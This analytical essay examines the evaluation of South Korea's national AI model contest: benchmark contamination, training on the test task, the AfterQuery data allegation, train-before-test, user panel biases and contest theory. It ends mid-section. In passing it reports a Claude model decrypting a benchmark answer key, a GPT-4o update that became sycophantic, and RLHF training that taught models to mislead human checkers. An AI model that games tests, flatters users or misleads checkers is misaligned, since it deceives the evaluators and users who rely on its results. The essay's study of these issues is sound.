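Benchmark rankings seem to disagree partly because some models have had more practice at a given task than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems, disagreed. The researchers then adapted every model to each task before testing it, and the two rankings became much more alike. A ministry that holds its contestants' models could try the same method, although short mathematics problems are very different from the agent tasks that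 make up a third of the AAII.

South Korea's own results show a similar split. On the AAII the order was Motif, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG. On the NIA benchmark's raw totals it was Upstage, SK Telecom, LG, Motif. The two tests rank three of the six pairs the same way, a tau of zero, but all three disagreements involve Motif. Motif may have been weaker in Korean, or its AAII score may have overstated its ability. The NIA scores were also close enough that luck could have affected the order.

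### Four teams, high stakes, free choice of data

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies covered many entrants competing for modest stakes, and the training data usually came with the task. A national contest differs in all three ways.

When a contest has few teams, the order of one or two particular pairs matters more than overall agreement between rankings. The ImageNet models spanned years of progress, so most pairs were far apart and a few swaps between neighbours barely affected overall agreement. A ministry that eliminates one of four teams needs to get the order of the bottom two right, and gaps between neighbours can be tiny. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one Llama model beat another less than half its size by 0.2 percentage points on a test of instruction following. Upstage and SK Telecom were about two points apart on the AAII, while Motif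 and LG were about 16 apart, so a ministry has much better grounds for trusting the order of Motif and LG.

The higher stakes in government contests make the Kaggle result, in particular, less relevant. The chips given to the survivors of South Korea's second round were valuable enough to justify a lot of work whose only use is to raise a score. Kaggle contestants rarely had a comparable reason to do such work, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a company with that reason would behave.

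The choice of training data matters most. Suppose that a model's score is its ability plus a boost from training material that resembles the test. Then

A's lead over B = (ability of A − ability of B) + (boost of A − boost of B)

When everyone trains on the same photographs, the boosts are similar and largely cancel. Companies building language models choose their own data, so their boosts can differ. Motif bought data for agent tasks from an American supplier, AfterQuery, though its chief executive denied that the aim was to raise benchmark scores, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*. Motif's first place on the AAII would be wholly an artefact only if its boost exceeded Upstage's by ten points, more than a fifth of its score. The image studies cannot rule out even that large a gap, because their contestants mostly could not choose their own training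 data.

So a ministry can reasonably conclude that a model with a wide lead on a public test would probably also lead on fresh questions of the same kind, provided that no team has had far more practice than the others. The finding gives much less support for drawing conclusions from narrow gaps, or for predicting performance in Korean conversation from performance in English coding.

This evidence gives almost no support to the 95% target, because the target depends on score levels, which failed to replicate. That is a problem for Motif's argument about purpose. Suppose the world's best model scores 90 on a test and a Korean model scores 85.5, or 95% as much. On a fresh test, the two might score 80 and 73. The ranking would be the same, but the Korean model would have only 91% of the leader's score.

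A stable capability ranking also doesn't show which model is safest. A government could commission a public safety benchmark that would be just as cheap, open and easy to repeat, and its ranking might well stay the same on new questions of the same type. But users will ask for things the benchmark's designers never thought of, and the ranking may not hold for those requests.

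## The case that benchmark scores will be gamed

Some firms now sell training data that resembles popular tests, and companies that build language models are free to buy it. 이's column predicts that if a ministry picked its national team by the AAII alone, every team would work only on that index from the next round, and public money would go towards raising their scores on a private American company's leaderboard.

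A team has four main ways to raise its model's score without a matching gain in ability. It can train on the test items, train on similar tasks, build many versions of a model and submit only the best scorer, or tune the prompt and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and time during a test. These methods differ in how dishonest they are and in whether an outsider could detect them, though critics tend to call them all cheating.

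| Route | Is it cheating? | Where traces might be |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising test items | Yes, if the team knew | Recited answers; lower scores on fresh questions |
| Training on the test task | Disputed, and common | Training data and purchase records, rarely the answers |
| Submitting the best of many variants | Only if the rules forbid it, or the public gets a different model | The team's or organiser's records of earlier attempts |
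| Tuning the prompt or harness | Not if everyone may do it and discloses it | The test settings; a rerun under common settings |

### Questions the model has seen

Of the ways to game a benchmark, memorising the questions is the easiest to test for, because someone can write new ones. The grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K have been online since 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on how often people solved the problems, how many steps a solution took and how large the answers were. A model that had learned the mathematics should do about equally well on both.

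Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was about 0.6, so memorization probably explains part of the drop but far from all. The scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped.

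That result is fairly reassuring about short mathematics problems, but the evidence on programming tests is worse. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model passes a task if its fix satisfies the project's tests. The original fixes are also public. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and gave two reasons.

One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected working solutions. The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used a model to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. In some cases, each could reproduce the original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

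The two faults make each other worse. Some of the tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply that name, but an equally capable model that hasn't will fail. If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be passed without memorization, a model that didn't rely on it could score at most about 84%, and the best models were already at about 81%. A ministry that rewarded a few extra points near that ceiling could easily be rewarding memorization.

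Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for strings of words that match test items, which misses problems whose names and numbers have been changed. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) instead searched by meaning in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. It found close equivalents for 78% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces, and exact copies of half the puzzles in a logic benchmark called ZebraLogic. In a separate experiment, training a model on equivalents of some benchmark questions also raised its scores on questions from the same benchmark for which it had seen no equivalent. Those gains came from getting better at the type of question rather than from remembering answers.

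### Practice on the same kind of task

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt measured the effect of such practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), which compared more than 50 language models. After adjusting for the computing power used to train each model, they found that those released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and about 17 points higher on GSM8K.

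The researchers then trained every model, old and new, on the same task material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared on both tests. This suggests that, for a given amount of computing, the newer models had scored higher mainly because they had already been trained more on the task.

The extra training might have hidden a real difference between the models, so the researchers tried to create the newer models' advantage artificially. They divided the older models into two groups and trained only one on the task material. A similar gap opened between the groups, even though the models were from the same generation. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU.

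Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors do not consider training on the test task malpractice, and I think most engineers would agree. A developer who finds that a model is bad at arithmetic should train it on arithmetic. The problem arises when a ministry takes the resulting score as evidence of broader ability.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reports an experiment in which training for one benchmark did not raise the score on another. The researchers trained a small model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On a test built from Arena-style questions, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons against a reference model when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9% when trained with the largest share. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve.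 A buyer who wanted a pleasant chat model might be happy with that result, but the higher win rate was not a sign of greater knowledge.

### Many attempts and favourable settings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about private testing on Chatbot Arena, which let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see their scores and choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them will on average be about two standard errors above their true level by luck alone.

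Luck can affect scores substantially. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, their scores were 17 points apart, with other companies' models ranked in between. LMArena, which runs the site, objected to the paper's simulations and said that every developer was free to decide how many models to submit. Open access answers the charge of favouritism, but the scores are still biased towards companies that can afford to build more variants. New votes on the chosen variant would gradually correct for luck, but they would not help if that variant really was better at pleasing voters and worse at other things.

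Meta also published an Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the model the public could download. Critics accused Meta of entering a version that suited the test. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said in an interview that the results had been touched up a little, according to 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 돈으로 사는 벤치마크 점수…AI 성능평가 공정성 우려*. Contest organizers can prevent this substitution by testing the exact files a team must release. They still cannot see the variants a team discarded, because anyone can run a public test in private as often as they like.

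Motif's three-point gain on the AAII between its July preview and its final version is typical of normal development and is not evidence that the company chose among many hidden variants.

A test score can depend as much on the prompt and the agent software as on the model. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by as much as 76 percentage points by changing only the prompt's formatting, such as the spacing and punctuation between fields. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but agent tests have more settings to adjust. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, Epoch AI reports a separate score for each pairing of model and agent software, because the software can change performance. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) found that changing the software on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by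 up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

Computing time is another setting that can affect a score. Noam Brown, a vice president of research at OpenAI, argues in remarks 김 reported during the Motif dispute that a single bar on a chart doesn't show how much a model improves when it can think for longer. He wants evaluators to plot performance against the amount of computing used. Such a plot would also show a ministry which team had relied on slow and expensive answers for its score.

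Models with web access can also find a test's answers online. Anthropic found in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a 1,266-question test of web research, had twice identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. In nine other cases it had come across leaked answers. Eleven questions hardly affect the total score, and Anthropic could find the cases because it had logs of the model's searches.

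Artificial Analysis limits this kind of gaming by running every model itself. Its co-founder George Cameron says it applies the same benchmarks to all models and does not change its method to suit particular ones (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). So a Korean contestant could not bring its own harness to the AAII, though it could train its model to work well with Artificial Analysis's. The user panels were more vulnerable because they judged websites. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, said usability depends on the interface and external tools as well as the model, and wanted evaluators to record which version and system they tested, 서 reported.

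### The AfterQuery allegation

In July 2026 남 described a trade in difficult training problems. An unnamed American data company had reportedly offered Korean firms mathematics problems at about 300,000 won each and told them that some Korean companies had already bought 5,000, which would have cost about 1.5 billion won. The seller had reason to exaggerate, but a company competing for chips worth about 40 billion won could afford that price. Two startup founders complained that money was starting to decide the rankings.

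Around the time of ICML, a machine-learning conference held in South Korea that July, the American data company AfterQuery reportedly approached teams in the national contest. According to 서, it pitched its data and methods as a way to raise scores on particular benchmarks. AfterQuery diagnoses a model's weak areas and supplies data and training methods to improve them. It says on its *Research* page that it has also helped create benchmarks, including one for spreadsheets and one for legal work. Neither was among the nine tests in the AAII.

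By mid-August, some people in the industry alleged that one or more contestants had analysed where their models lost AAII points and then bought or built similar training data. 김 (2026), in *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트*, made clear that they did not allege that anyone had trained on the actual questions and answers. The ministry said before the result that it was also checking whether models were over-optimised for particular tests.

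It asked Artificial Analysis about this. According to The Asia Business Daily, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the 18 August briefing that the firm had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and that its reply indicated no significant problem. An industry source told 서 that this could not settle the matter, because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs through its API, the connection through which outside software sends it questions. Those outputs do not show what data a developer used or how.

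Nine days later, suspicion fell on a specific company, AfterQuery. It had announced on LinkedIn that it was the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and had listed the model's results on four benchmarks, 서 reported. Two of them, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a banking test called τ³-Banking, were part of the AAII at the time, and a third had been part of it earlier. In the banking test, a model plays a customer service agent, searches hundreds of internal documents and changes customers' accounts.

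Lim Jung-hwan, Motif's chief executive, said that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent task and that a generally useful model needs such data. He said the data might raise the score by a point or two, but would do so by making the model a better agent. 이 wrote that Motif had bought data related to the AAII, that the company denied any separate training to raise its score, and that nobody had confirmed any cheating. Some other contestants still complained that Motif was attacking the government's evaluation without answering questions about its own model, according to 장, 김 and 이.

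Nobody has shown that Motif or any other team cheated. Lim's explanation is plausible, since a company that wants to sell agents needs data to train them on. The results AfterQuery chose to advertise show what its customers value, but not which data Motif bought or how that data affected the model. The surviving rivals had all scored at least ten points below Motif on the AAII, so they also had an interest in the matter. An official at one of them told 서 that a developer can raise even a fairly small model's score by concentrating on particular benchmarks, and wanted benchmarks to count for less.

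How much could such practice have been worth? Suppose the banking test carried half of the AAII's 34% weight for agent tasks and Terminal-Bench half of its 24% for coding, so that together they made up 29% of the index. For practice on those two tests to account for the whole of Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage, it would have had to add about 34 points to each:

10 / 0.29 ≈ 34

A 17-point boost on each, equal to the gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and his coauthors found on GSM8K, would have added about 5 points to the AAII, or 1.2 points to the contest total. This is only a rough guide, because GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics rather than agent tasks. A boost of that size would explain half of Motif's lead, so the company would still be first without it. But 1.2 points is more than the gap between SK Telecom and Upstage (0.7) or between Upstage and LG (0.9), so a boost could move a team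 up a place in a close finish.

Practice made no difference to who survived in August. Motif finished last, and if practice raised its score, it would have finished last by a wider margin without practice.

### What a memorisation check can find

Artificial Analysis told 김 that it reviews models' answers, reasoning, run logs and score distributions for unusual jumps and signs of tuning to a single test. These records contain more than the final answers, so they are somewhat more useful than the industry source suggested. The reasoning reveals tuning when a model states a correct result without doing the work or recalls a detail missing from the question. The company did not say whether it had ever found a case or what it would do if it did. A ministry that awards 25 points on the index should know whether the company would remove the score, retest the model or warn the public.

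Even a good check for memorisation misses practice. Split a score into three parts:

score on published questions = ability + practice + memory

score on fresh questions of the same kind = ability + practice

The difference between a model's scores on published questions and on fresh ones measures only memorization. Suppose a model has an underlying ability of 50, and training on thousands of similar tasks adds 15 points. It scores 65 on both sets of questions, so comparing the scores reveals no problem. In a sense there is none, because the model can do these tasks, but it may do no better than a 50-point model on the tasks that users bring.

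The leading models scored about the same on GSM1k's new problems as on the old ones, so they had not relied much on remembered answers. But they could have practised on any number of grade-school problems, which would have raised both scores and so would not show up in the difference between them.

To detect practice, an evaluator has to test a different kind of task that draws on the same ability, or examine the training itself. Artificial Analysis argues that its mix of tests partly does the first, since gains that do not spread to other tasks have a limited effect on the total. The mix does dilute practice on a single test, but it protects less well against a supplier that sells data for several, and a team can see how the tests are weighted and choose which to focus on. In September the company raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 40%, which Cameron said was unrelated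 to Motif. Private questions are harder to memorise, but a team can still practise for them if it knows what kind of task to expect.

Artificial Analysis says it will keep changing the tests, weights and marking in its index so that developers cannot aim at them. 이 points out that the ministry nonetheless wrote the index into a fixed table of points and published it in advance. Contestants need some notice of the rules, but the ministry could have announced the abilities it meant to test without naming every test.

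Inspecting the training itself is more promising, and a ministry is better placed to do it than a private index. South Korea had already read training logs and traced the origin of Naver's components to enforce its independence rule. It could also require teams to list the data they bought and who sold it. One industry source noted that SK Telecom had openly brought a data company into its consortium, and wanted Motif to publish its model's performance before and after using AfterQuery's data. That comparison would be informative if it included agent tasks unlike those AfterQuery had prepared the model for. Equal gains on those tasks and the AAII's tests would support Lim's account, while a large gain on the AAII's tests alone would look like benchmaxxing.

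### Giving every model the same practice

Evaluators can instead accept that practice will happen and try to make it equal. In train-before-test, they give every model the same training on a task before measuring it. Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Without the extra training, the rankings on two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models on average (a Kendall's tau of about 0.52). With it, they agreed on about 88% (a tau of about 0.76).

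Four contestants make six pairs, so two tests would on average rank 0.7 pairs differently instead of 1.4. That would help a ministry that has to eliminate one team, and it is what one would expect if uneven practice had been scrambling the rankings. But the closer agreement could also arise partly because the tests now measure how well a model learns a task from a standard course of training, rather than how well it can do the task before that training.

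The computing is cheap for simple tasks. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, of which it uses about 13 billion at a time, according to 서. A common estimate of training cost is six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. The MMLU material in the 2024 study came to about 30 million tokens, which the models read three times:

6 × 13 billion × 90 million ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ operations

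One B200 chip running efficiently could do this in about two hours. Training all of the model's parameters would take roughly 5 terabytes of memory, so the evaluator would have to spread the job over about 28 chips, and in practice the work would go more slowly. The job would still need very little computing power compared with the thousand or so chips that each surviving team received.

The training material would cost much more, because most of the AAII's tests lack the large stocks of practice questions that MMLU and GSM8K have. At the 300,000 won per problem that 남 reported, 5,000 problems for each of nine tests would cost 13.5 billion won, about a third of what one team's chips cost for half a year. Agent tasks would probably cost more than mathematics problems, because someone has to build a working environment for each task and a model has to make many long attempts to learn it. Reusing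 the material from round to round would save money, but contestants would soon learn what was in it.

Teams could also dispute the training itself. A learning rate that suits one model can damage another, and a team that lost after the ministry had altered its model would have a better grievance than Motif's. The ministry could let each team choose its settings within limits, but that would take more computing and add another thing to tune. The ministry would also need every model's weights. It can demand them from its own contestants but not from American companies that keep theirs secret, so the method could not support the 95% target. The extra training also would not remove a model's memory of test items from its earlier training.

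So I would not run the whole contest this way. It would be more realistic to spot-check one or two tests where people suspect uneven practice, by preparing the models equally and seeing whether their order changes. In August the obvious choices would have been the banking test and Terminal-Bench. If Motif had kept its lead, that would have been a far better reply to its critics than the absence of memorised answers.

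The remedy of giving every contestant extra training works poorly for safety tests. A ministry wants to know how the model that people will use behaves, and extra training changes that behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that further training could weaken the safeguards of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo even when the training data was harmless. Training every contestant on safety questions could instead make them all look safer than the versions they release. The ministry would have to test safety on the models without the extra training, where a team that had already practised on similar questions would keep its advantage.

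## The case for expert and user judgement

Human judgement is an obvious remedy for benchmaxxing, because a company can buy thousands of practice problems for a benchmark but can't buy the questions that 234 strangers will think to ask a model. South Korea's ministry gave its expert committee and two user panels 60 of the 100 points. Even if nobody gamed a test, the ministry would have had reason to use human judges, because it wanted a model that Korean companies and public offices would use, and a high rank on an international index does not show that they will.

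### Fit for use in Korea

Money Today reported that the ministry wanted to assess practical usability, potential for real deployment and each team's contribution to the country's AI industry. Its AI policy chief, Kim Kyung-man, said the ministry had raised the committee's points for wider use from 10 to 15, and given users 25 points, to serve the programme's purpose.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, made a fuller argument in a column the day after the result. The AAII tests English, so it does not directly cover Korean legal and administrative language. It also does not measure whether a company can run the model on its own servers, or what a finished job costs when an agent has to call the model dozens of times. Lee considers a high score a sign of promise, but thinks only repeated use by real customers can show that the model works.

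Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, nearly conceded the point about language when he told 김 that the company had less Korean data than its rivals. He said it had put global competition first, so it lacked the capacity to perfect its Korean as well. That may be a sensible business strategy, but a contest decided by the AAII alone would have rewarded a national model for neglecting Korean.

Ordinary users can spot this kind of neglect quickly. *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that Motif's public beta garbled the national anthem in July, apparently using Latin letters for a Korean verb ending and mixing meaningless English words into the lyrics. Upstage's beta made up new lyrics when someone asked for the fourth verse. Upstage survived the August round, so the anthem errors explain little about the result, but they do show that people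 can find faults that an English index misses.

A jury may also notice when a team has tuned its model to one test, because the model will be good at that test's tasks and disappointing at everything else. Motif's results fit this pattern, but they also fit a good model on a poor website. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, argues that Motif lost its user points on interface, stability and access, and calls its model capable but not yet a product. The ministry says the testers judged the quality of the answers as well as the design of the site. Without the testers' comments, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

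### Lee's limit on a foreign index

Lee wants ministries to use an index like the AAII either as a pass/fail test or at a weight of 20–30%. Lee wrote, in remarks quoted by 서, that at any higher weight the national budget "is optimised towards a foreign leaderboard". A higher weight would also let a private American company redirect Korean research by changing its tests.

The AAII's 25% weight in August was already within Lee's range. Motif would have overtaken LG only if the ministry had raised that weight to about 38% or more and scaled down the other components to fit. If the ministry had used the index as a pass/fail test, Motif would have finished 6.6 points short of third place instead of 3.2.

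Limiting the AAII's weight reduces teams' incentive to raise their scores on it less than it seems to. On average, the four teams had already earned 87% of the points on the NIA benchmark, which left about two more to gain. They had earned 38% of the points on the AAII, which left more than 15, though some of those were out of reach for any current model. A team looking for extra points would still start with the AAII. Lee's pass/fail option addresses this better, because a team gains nothing by scoring above the passing mark.

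### Who the judges were

The committee had ten outside members: five from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes. They read written submissions and questioned the teams, according to Kim (2026), in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo*. The ministry drops each team's highest and lowest marks, which protects a team against one hostile judge but not two. If eight judges give a team 28 points and two give it 18, one 28 and one 18 are dropped, and the remaining 18 pulls the average down to 26.75.

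The public panel had 1,400 applicants for 200 places, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026). The ministry based its quotas on the resident register, and 185 of the 200 people it drew took part (서, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, 2026). The quotas made the panel resemble the country in age and sex, but its members had all volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than most Koreans.

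Both user panels, even the one of 49 startup heads, were large enough to detect a big difference between models. On the five-point scale, each gave Motif about 2.8 and LG about 3.8. If individual marks typically vary by one point, chance would shift the gap between two models by about 0.2 in the smaller panel and 0.1 in the larger one. Chance in the selection of testers therefore doesn't explain Motif's deficit. But a larger panel only reduces random error, and wouldn't correct a prejudice that most testers share.

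### Points for distribution

The committee could award points for wider impact to a plan for distributing a model. Upstage had signed a contract in May to buy a stake in the operator of Daum, a Korean web portal, and said it would use the portal to bring its model to the public. In their published comments, the experts listed the Daum link among Upstage's strengths, according to 안.

안 had earlier praised the plan as clever distribution, but then had second thoughts. When another company's portal adopts a model, someone with no stake in the model has judged it worth using, but a developer that buys a portal gets users for its model without that judgement. If the criteria treat the two alike, it is safer for contestants to buy a portal than to persuade another company to adopt their model. 안 thinks Upstage's main motive was probably to grow before its stock market listing, so this is not a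 clear case of a company chasing points, though it shows how one could.

안 nevertheless defends the result, arguing that the programme was closer to procurement than to a competition. A government choosing a supplier for years of service should care about capital, staff, servers and distribution. SK Telecom has phone subscribers, LG has affiliates and devices, and Motif had about 30 developers. Comparing these resources is a reasonable way to choose a supplier, but it mostly measures the company. A ministry that wants evidence about the model could count only customers who were free to choose a rival model.

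Some people in the industry also doubted the committee's technical marks. One expert told Kim that LG had enlarged its model without doing the later training properly, and saw nothing innovative in it. Another suspected that conflicts of interest had kept the best-qualified people off the committee. These critics were anonymous and may have had interests of their own, but the committee published too little of its reasoning to answer them.

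### Familiar faces

During the National Assembly's annual audit of government in October 2026, opposition legislator Kim Jang-gyeom said that five of the eight judges who chose a replacement team in February had served on earlier panels. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, also reported that three of the five had sat on the January committee. Kim asked whether it was fair for people who had just eliminated companies to choose the replacement.

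This overlap casts little doubt on the August result. According to 김, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which helps run the contest, said it understood that no expert had served on both the January and August committees. The February judges had admitted Motif.

More importantly, Kim found that about 67% of the expert users were the same people in January and August, which would be about 33 of the 49. These repeat testers had already tried earlier models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, but not Motif's. They can judge progress, but they may also score a familiar product more generously.

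The government had said that suitable judges were scarce. Kim pointed out that 4,326 of the 7,521 assessors on NIPA's register had not served in five years, while the busiest tenth of those who had served did 38% of the work. The register covers far more than AI, so these figures don't prove that thousands of qualified judges were available. NIPA's president, Park Yun-gyu, said the agency usually draws candidates at random and then recruits those who are available, and he promised to look at the overlap again.

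### Names on the models

Testers in both rounds knew which company had made each model. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry had agreed to this with the teams because it thought testers could identify a model from its answers to a few prompts. Some contestants replied that hiding the names would still be better, even if testers might guess them.

Good evidence supports the ministry's view on identification, at least for machines. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97% of the time. A human tester with no training data would do much worse, unless the model answered when asked who had made it, and organisers can filter out those answers.

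Nobody knows how much the names mattered in August, but it is possible to work out how much they would have had to matter. One point on the five-point scale was worth three contest points from the expert users and two from the public. Motif missed third place by 3.2 points, so the names decided its elimination only if they cost it this much against LG on both panels:

3.2 / (3 + 2) = 0.64

That is about two-thirds of the gap between the two companies. Upstage, also a startup, scored about 3.6, so testers were not simply rewarding conglomerates. But Upstage was much better known than Motif.

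An effect of that size would be large but not absurd. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) gave the same computer science papers to two groups of reviewers, only one of which could see the authors' names. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would favour a paper from a top company. Those reviewers were experts with time to read, whereas the Korean testers had only a short trial.

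Blinding would help even if some testers worked out the names. If knowing the names had lowered Motif's score by the full 3.2 points, and only a quarter of the testers had been able to work them out, the loss would have fallen to about 0.8 points. The ministry could also measure the effect by showing the names to half of the public panel and hiding them from the rest. With about 92 people in each half, a bias of 0.64 would be roughly three times the chance error.

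By early November the ministry and the three remaining teams were discussing whether to hide both company and model names in the third round, and one industry source told 김 that they were leaning towards doing so. On 26 November NIPA said it was working on a way for users to judge neutrally, but it would not say whether that meant hiding the names. The evaluation is due to finish in mid-February 2027. Hiding the names will probably matter less then than it would have in August, because the least-known company is no longer in the contest.

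### What people vote for

Hiding the names would not stop testers from rewarding the wrong things in the answers. Length is the best-documented example. In *Does Style Matter?*, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang (2024) separated the effects of style from those of the model in votes on Chatbot Arena, which hides the names. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. They estimate that between two otherwise equally good models, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the votes.

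A developer can combine several such advantages. In April 2025, Meta's conversational version of Llama 4 ranked second on Chatbot Arena, while the public version entered at 32nd. The gap is large, but style may not explain all of it, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

People also like models that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, even though those answers made them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

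In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the metrics looked good.

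The OpenAI case is probably the best argument for an expert panel, because the experts noticed what both the tests and the users had missed. It does little to support the Korean user panels, whose votes resemble the signal that misled OpenAI.

### A second proxy

Goodhart's law also applies to judgement, because a juror's mark is a proxy too. A team can raise it with longer answers, a warmer tone, a smoother website or a portal of its own. Lee seems to recognise this, and asks for usability to be judged on reproducible measurements, such as response times, running costs and field trial results, instead of an "impression vote". These would be harder to improve through style or presentation, but teams would still target them.

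Two proxies are still better than one if they go wrong in different ways. In the simple model from the first section, half of a team's lead on one noisy score reflects real quality. If a ministry averages two equally noisy scores with unrelated errors, two-thirds of the lead does. If both scores share the same errors, the second adds nothing.

Benchmarks and juries mostly have different weaknesses. Practice on banking tasks will not impress a pensioner asking about the national anthem, and flattery does not help a model fix software. But both can miss the same fault. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and found that their error rates on tasks such as medical questions rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, though their scores on standard benchmarks held up. A team that did this before a user trial might gain votes and lose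 nothing on the AAII while making its model less reliable.

### What a short trial shows about safety

Users can spot some failures, such as a garbled anthem or a website that stops responding, but they are much worse at spotting confident mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. Training the model on human approval, as developers usually do, did not make it more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

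Rare failures are harder still. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in 1,000, and each of the 234 testers sends it 20 requests. The chance that a given tester sees a dangerous answer is about 2%:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

If one in 1,000 of a model's answers were dangerous, about five testers would see one. If each of those testers took two points off the model's mark, the model would lose about 0.2 of the contest's 100 points. But with a million users each sending 20 requests a day, it would give 20,000 dangerous answers daily.

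Most testers also have no reason to ask for anything dangerous, and finding safety failures takes expert attackers. If a tester does make a borderline request, a safer model may refuse and seem unhelpful, so the user vote can favour a less safe model that complies. The expert committee could do better because it can ask teams how they test for harm and what they found, but it would be judging each team's own account of its model's safety, which the team can also prepare in advance.

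## What contest theory predicts about effort on safety

Tests and juries assess only part of a model's safety, so its overall safety depends heavily on how much safety work teams do when little of it will show in their scores. Economists study such choices with contest theory, in which rivals put effort into winning a prize and the losers can't recover theirs.

### How hard teams compete

In a Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980, effort works like raffle tickets. A team's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort:

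chance of winning = own effort / total effort

Measure effort in units that cost 1 each, and let V be the value of the prize in the same units. If a team spends x and each of its n − 1 rivals spends y, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x

The team should add effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs:

V × (n − 1)y / (x + (n − 1)y)² = 1

Equal teams spend equal amounts, so x = y and

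x = V(n − 1) / n²

When five teams compete for a prize worth V, each spends 0.16V, for a total of 0.8V. With two teams, each spends 0.25V, for a total of 0.5V. A ministry that eliminates teams without changing the prize therefore gets more work from each remaining team but less in total. With n teams, each team's expected profit is V/n², or 0.04V when there are five.

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modelled luck differently. In their tournament the highest measured output always wins, and luck enters through errors in the measurement. For two equal teams with bell-curve errors of typical size σ, and a cost of half the square of effort, the result is

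effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) / (2σ√π)

Doubling the error in the scores halves the effort, because a little more work is then less likely to decide who wins. A ministry can make up for this with a larger prize. Lazear and Rosen found that pay by rank can produce the same efficient effort as pay by output if workers don't mind risk.

### When effort leaves safety

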